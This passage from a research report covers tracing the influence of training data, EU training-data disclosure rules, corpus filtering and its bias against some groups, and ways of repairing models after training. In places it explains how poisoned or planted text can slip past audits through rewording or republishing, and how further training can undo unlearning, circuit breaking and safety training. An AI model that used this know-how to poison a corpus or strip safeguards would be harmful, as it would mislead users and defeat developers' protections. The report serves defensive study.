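MAGIC's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Each question takes three to five times as much as training the model, so 100 questions would take as much as 300 to 500 training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this by analysing mixtures of questions and estimating the separate results, but its language model had only 92 million weights. TrackStar needs less computation per question, but its index for C4 took up 87 terabytes,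 and at the same rate an index for Dolma 3 would take up about 3,200 terabytes.

### Can researchers trust the attributions?

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested TrackStar and two related methods on text whose effect had been measured by retraining. The researchers trained a small model on Wikipedia, then trained a second without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact the first model had learned, such as Paris and France. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one half if that name was not too common. Accuracy on facts that Wikipedia covered fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so the second model could often work out the answer from other text.

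For the facts the model lost, at most 26% of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both halves of the fact. With one method, most of the other sentences mentioned only one half. On average, all three methods scored the relevant text higher than the rest of the corpus, so they may be better at identifying the kind of text that mattered than at finding the page from which a model learned a claim.

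Checking attributions by retraining takes a lot of computation even for small models. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* that it took about 5,700 GPU hours. Most users of attribution methods will skip this check, although *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores poorly predicted what happened when researchers removed or reweighted data. Results can also depend on the method, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports a desired claim. Brazilek and colleagues' study of animal-welfare edits used two methods but never ranked more than 236 passages at once, which is much easier than finding the same passages in a full corpus.

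### What audits miss

A little rewording can defeat a search for copied text. A 20-word sentence contains 16 five-word sequences, and replacing every fifth word changes all of them. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found a similar weakness in OLMoTrace. After the researchers renamed the variables in code, OLMoTrace was much worse than another method at finding the source of passages longer than 15 tokens. A search by meaning would catch more rewritten propaganda, but it would also return news reports and rebuttals of the same claim.

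Counting websites misses propaganda that other sites republish. Most of the official Chinese text in CulturaX was on sites that were not known government or news outlets.

Some planted text also looks ordinary. It is normal for a reader to comment that they prefer Boeing to Airbus, and an auditor would have no reason to search for such comments unless they already suspected a campaign.

Effects spread over many documents are particularly hard to attribute. Suppose 1,000 pages make a false claim and 1,000 contradict it. If nothing else distinguishes them, the prediction with the lowest loss gives the false claim a probability of 50%. Removing one of the false pages would lower that probability by only 0.025 percentage points, so a method that scores pages one at a time could easily overlook all of them. Adding up the separate effects of the 1,000 false pages gives 25 points, but removing them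 all would lower the probability by 50 points, to zero. MAGIC adds up the effects of single documents in this way, so it can badly misjudge the effect of a large campaign.

### What developers have to disclose

Outsiders cannot use most of these methods on leading commercial models, because the companies keep the data and weights private. But Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (July 2025) set a minimum standard for these summaries. Providers must list the websites that supplied the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Another firm, Slaughter and May, notes that providers can give less detail about licensed data and must publish the summary by the time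 they put a model on the EU market.

The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce it until a year later. For models that were already on the market, the deadline is 2 August 2027. 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the office can now demand documents, evaluate models and order changes. Members of the public can also report suspected violations. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

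The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But its unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October, the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

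An auditor could learn from a summary that a large state news site was one of a model's main sources, then collect the site's articles from Common Crawl and use them in memorisation tests. But a list of the largest websites would probably leave out a small site with 250 poisoned pages, and it would not show that a machine manufacturer's site had republished official news. The summary also contains no text to search, so the auditor could not count how often a claim appears or estimate the claim's effect. The template was meant partly to help enforce copyright and data protection law, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. For that purpose, knowing whose text a company used is more useful than knowing whether the text was true.

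Companies could let outsiders check much more without releasing their corpora. OLMoTrace works with any model whose operator has the full training data, so a company could offer a similar search. One obstacle is that the results might expose private or copyrighted text.

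## What does filtering remove, and what does it cost?

Most developers filter their training corpora. The usual filters target pornography, abuse, personal details and badly written text, but they don't check whether a page is true. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that most pretraining still relies on simple rules, such as lists of banned web addresses and swear words, which remove only a little harmful text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer pipeline that removes duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal details. Its developers plan to add filters for individual harms later.

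### What each tool can catch

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys 55 technical reports and sorts the methods for keeping harmful text out of training data into eight types. The simplest is a site blocklist. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes a corpus whose developers took a list of about 3.7 million adult web addresses from a collection that schools use to restrict internet access. A blocklist can exclude a false claim on a listed propaganda site, but not the same claim on an unlisted site.

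A word list rejects any text that contains a banned word, whatever the context. A toxicity classifier is a program trained on examples that people have labelled abusive or acceptable. A quality classifier compares a page with examples of good writing. A polite, fluent false claim can pass all three filters. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that quality classifiers help mainly by throwing out noise, and that the pages they keep don't closely resemble the good examples. One classifier favoured short texts because its good examples were shorter than ordinary web pages.

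| Tool | What it responds to | Effect on a fluent false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Site blocklist | The page's address | Removes it from listed sites only |
| Word list | Single words | None, unless the page contains a listed word |
| Toxicity classifier | Abusive language | Usually none |
| Quality classifier | Style and form | Usually none, and may favour a well-written page |
| Deduplication | Repeated text | Removes copies but leaves one, and misses retellings |
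| Weighting by source | Where the page comes from | Weakens it if the source has a low weight |
| Machine rewriting | Wording | Usually none, because most claims survive |
| Classifier for one subject | Resemblance to labelled examples | Can remove it, if developers have suitable examples |

A classifier is unlikely to catch a false claim on an unfamiliar site unless it was trained on that claim or its subject. Developers would have to know about the claim first. The classifier might also confuse pages that repeat the claim with pages that debunk it, since both mention the same people and events.

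### Why an accurate classifier can remove mostly good text

Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, and 0.1% of them, or a million, are propaganda. A classifier catches 95% of the propaganda and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. Filtering removes 950,000 propaganda documents and leaves 50,000. It also removes about 20 million of the other 999 million documents, so only about 4.5% of what it removes is propaganda.

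A developer could run a second classifier on the flagged documents and remove only those it also flags. The table assumes that the second classifier is as accurate as the first and that their mistakes are unrelated.

| | One classifier | Two classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda removed | 950,000 | 902,500 |
| Good documents removed | 19,980,000 | 399,600 |
| Propaganda left in | 50,000 | 97,500 |
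| Share of removed documents that are propaganda | 4.5% | 69% |

Classifiers trained on similar examples make many of the same mistakes, so in practice the second one would help less than this. People could check the documents instead, but reviewing the 21 million that the first classifier flagged would take about 349,000 hours at a minute each.

Losing 20 million good documents may do little harm if they are a random 2% of the corpus. The pipeline for Dolma 3 discards a far larger share. The loss is more serious if the documents are concentrated in one subject. If the corpus had 40 million honest pages about politics and all 20 million lost documents were among them, the filter would delete half of them.

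A classifier's test score may not reveal this problem. A common score is:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of flagged documents that are propaganda, and R is the share of the propaganda that the classifier flags. On a test with equal numbers of propaganda and good documents, the classifier in the example would have a P of 98% and an F1 of 0.96, but in the corpus its P is 4.5% and its F1 is 0.09.

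Real pages can also differ from the documents used to test a filter. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe an attempt at Anthropic to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. They tested their classifiers on documents that a language model had written. One based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. But when they used it as a second check on real training data, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that the machine-written documents were too unlike real ones.

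### Whose writing do filters remove?

The developers of C4 dropped every page that contained a word from a list made to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues grouped a sample of 100,000 removed documents by topic and found that only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics.

The researchers also estimated the dialect of each document with a program trained on tweets. The list removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in the English associated with Hispanic Americans, but 6.2% of those in the English associated with white Americans. They warned that models trained without this text would work badly for the people who write it.

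Quality filters had biases too. In 2022, researchers tested the filter used for GPT-3 on articles from American high school newspapers. The filter tended to give higher ratings to articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its ratings did not match measures of factual accuracy or literary merit.

GPT-3's filter compared pages with Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had recommended. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a filter modelled on Wikipedia mostly keeps third-person, semi-formal Standard American English. Some developers have since asked a language model to rate pages against a written definition of quality. DCLM's developers trained a small classifier and adopted it because it led to higher benchmark scores. These newer filters may favour different writers from GPT-3's, but high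 benchmark scores don't show that the pages they keep are accurate.

Stranisci and Hardmeier compared several filters on web pages from August 2024. The table shows how much of the text mentioning people in each group the filters removed. "Post-colonial" includes some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
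|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| A small toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter modelled on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The toxicity classifier removed much less text than the word list, but both removed text about women roughly two to three times as often as text about men. The quality filters removed more of the text about men. The researchers counted only people with an entry in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, so the results mainly describe text about well-known people.

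C4's word list still did badly in a newer test. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) studied sentences flagged by at least one of four filters. The word list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. A list of slurs showed a small difference in the opposite direction.

Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. One flagged sentence praised an African-American drag queen character. The usual error rate may be lower, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

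### The case for filtering

The best evidence for filtering comes from experiments with specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They had a language model extract technical terms from 24,453 specialist documents, then removed every training document that contained at least two of these terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training.

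They also tried a more selective filter in the final stage, using a classifier to review the documents that contained these terms. This filter removed 4.96% of the documents at that stage, compared with 9.36% for filtering by the terms alone. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models, which had 6.9 billion weights, had much less knowledge of the target subject and no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. The missing knowledge was also hard to add later, even with 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the subject. Methods that suppress knowledge after training had failed after less than a tenth as much further training. But the filtered models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt, for example when a search tool supplied it.

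Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect at Anthropic. Their chosen filter reduced a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since random guessing would score 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

The model did not become significantly worse at code, mathematics or general knowledge.

### Why keeping some toxic text can help

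Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found that a model trained on some abusive text can be easier to keep polite than one trained without it. They trained models with about a billion weights on C4 and varying amounts of text from 4chan, up to a quarter of the total. They kept the amount of C4 text the same so that no model had less clean text to learn from.

They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity as the model generates text. The table shows the toxicity of the models' text on a scale from 0 to 100.

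| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Training on 4chan text made the uncorrected model more toxic, but every correction then worked better. Steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering left the model trained on 4chan less toxic than strong steering left the clean model, and it harmed prediction less. For steering, the benefit was greatest when about 10% of the training text came from 4chan.

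The researchers think this happens because a model has to represent more concepts than its internal activity has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They measure the overlap for concept i as:

Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

Each v is an arrow of length 1 pointing in a concept's direction. E is 0 if the arrow is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. If the arrow for toxicity lay close to the one for slang, steering the model away from toxicity would also make it worse at slang. In a tiny test model, rare patterns overlapped more with others, and the overlap fell as the researchers made those patterns more common. A model trained on more abuse may therefore represent it with less overlap, which would make it easier to suppress without side effects.

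These models were small and trained on no more than 26 billion tokens. The researchers also measured toxicity with Perspective API, and Sap and colleagues had questioned its scores for anti-Black posts.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two sets of results. A model can learn a technical procedure only from the few documents that describe it, so removing those documents prevents the model from learning it. A model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to try to help with a harmful request, so it can behave this way without having read many examples. It may also need some familiarity with bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. Consistent with this, they found that the models in *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) that were trained on data filtered for general harmfulness did not consistently resist later harmful training better than unfiltered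 ones.

These experiments didn't test whether filtering stops a model from repeating a false claim. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, filtering should work well for an invented fact that appears on only 200 pages, because a model has nowhere else to learn it, and less well for a prejudice spread across millions of pages.

The result also depends on how many rebuttals of the claim the filter removes. Suppose 1,000 pages repeat a false claim and 1,000 rebut it. If a filter removes 95% of both groups, 50 of each remain, and the best prediction still gives the false claim a probability of 50%. If it removes 95% of the false pages but only 10% of the rebuttals, the probability falls to about 5%. Removing every page on the subject would leave the model with no knowledge to check a false page against if it later retrieves one.

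### Who decides what is harmful?

Companies define harm differently. Stranisci and colleagues tested three guardrails, which are models that screen the text going into and out of a chatbot, on sentences that none of their filters had flagged. More than two-thirds of the sentences that Meta's Llama Guard marked as unsafe fell under its categories for intellectual property and privacy. Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, classed 22.8% of the sentences it marked as unsafe as "politically sensitive".

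Outsiders often cannot find out which definition a developer used to filter a corpus. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that reports on newer models tended to contain less information about filtering than earlier reports. They found no mention of filters for harmful text in the reports on DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2.

China has written its definition of "illegal and unhealthy" information into a national standard for generative AI, and the definition covers political opinions as well as dangerous material. A draft of the standard, translated by Georgetown University's ETO project as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, requires providers to assess each source before collecting its data. They must not use a source if more than 5% of its information is illegal and unhealthy.

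Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* lists nine undesirable types of information, such as exaggerated headlines, and 11 illegal ones, including content that opposes the basic principles of China's constitution, which enshrines the leadership of the Communist Party. CSET, a Georgetown research centre, translated a related draft as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. Its introduction explains that "safety" includes preventing disinformation and protecting people from physical harm, but also censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

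Suppose a developer samples 1,000 articles from a newspaper run by Chinese exiles and finds that 60 contain forbidden criticism. That is 6%, which is over the limit, so the developer has to leave out the whole newspaper, including its weather reports. A state newspaper's false claims would count towards the limit only if the assessor was willing to call them false. The rule could therefore remove independent reporting while keeping the official articles that Waight and colleagues found in large numbers.

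China issued the final standard in April 2025. It is a recommendation and not legally binding, according to ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*. But it largely repeats a technical document from February 2024. According to ETO's translation, that document tells companies to assess their services against its requirements and submit the results when they register with the government. The Chinese text also defines a pass rate for training data as the share of sampled items that contain none of 31 listed risks. In the introduction to its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, CSET questions whether the stricter requirements are enforceable when Chinese companies are competing so fiercely.

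### Can developers repair a model after training?

Graf and colleagues warn that undoing planted material may require retraining from scratch, but ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the planted preference in their largest model. Extra training also removed most traces of the fictional Jones Foods from Anthropic's model.

But a model may give better answers and still retain what it learned earlier. O'Brien and colleagues quote research describing fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain in the model and can be revived with a little more training. Li and colleagues cite a similar finding that preference training bypassed the mechanism behind toxic text without removing it. This can matter in practice. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, misaligned answers returned when a prompt resembled the bad training data.

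Unlearning methods try to remove specific knowledge from a trained model. One approach trains the model to predict unwanted text badly while still predicting other text well, by minimising:

L = L(text to keep) − λ × L(text to forget)

L is the loss, and λ controls how strongly the model is pushed to forget. If λ is too small, the knowledge remains, and if it is too large, the model may also lose useful abilities. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which unlearning failed in both ways.

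O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, which trains small additions to the model so that unwanted text produces internal activity unrelated to what it produced before, while other text still produces much the same activity. They report that several hundred steps of further training can consistently undo existing methods of this kind. Unlike filtering, circuit breaking could stop a model from using unwanted information in the prompt. The two methods worked best together, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the information.

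Editing methods locate and change the weights or internal activity that encode a particular fact, so in theory they could correct a single false claim without affecting anything else. But Slocum and colleagues found that the methods they tried did not implant claims deeply, whereas training on thousands of varied documents often did. A developer who wants to correct a false claim may therefore do better to train the model on many documents that state the true version.

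O'Brien and colleagues tried a similar approach in reverse, using false documents to overwrite models' accurate knowledge of biology. It failed, and often increased the models' scores on the dangerous subject. They suspect that the documents familiarised the models with biology in general, and that the false details were too inconsistent for the models to form a coherent belief. Accurate documents about a single claim should be easier to keep consistent.

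How permanent a repair has to be depends on who can change the model and how strongly they want to. Someone who wants help with a weapon has a strong reason to recover suppressed knowledge, but few people would make that effort to get a chatbot to repeat an old hoax. If a company runs the model on its own computers, users cannot retrain it, so further training may be enough if the company tests the result with many different prompts. Anyone can fine-tune a downloadable model, and Li and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning undid much of a model's safety training, even unintentionally.

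Retraining from scratch is the surest way to remove a document's influence, but if the developers' filter misses the document, the new model will learn from it too. If the bad material entered during midtraining or fine-tuning, developers can return to a version of the model saved before that stage and repeat only the training from that point.
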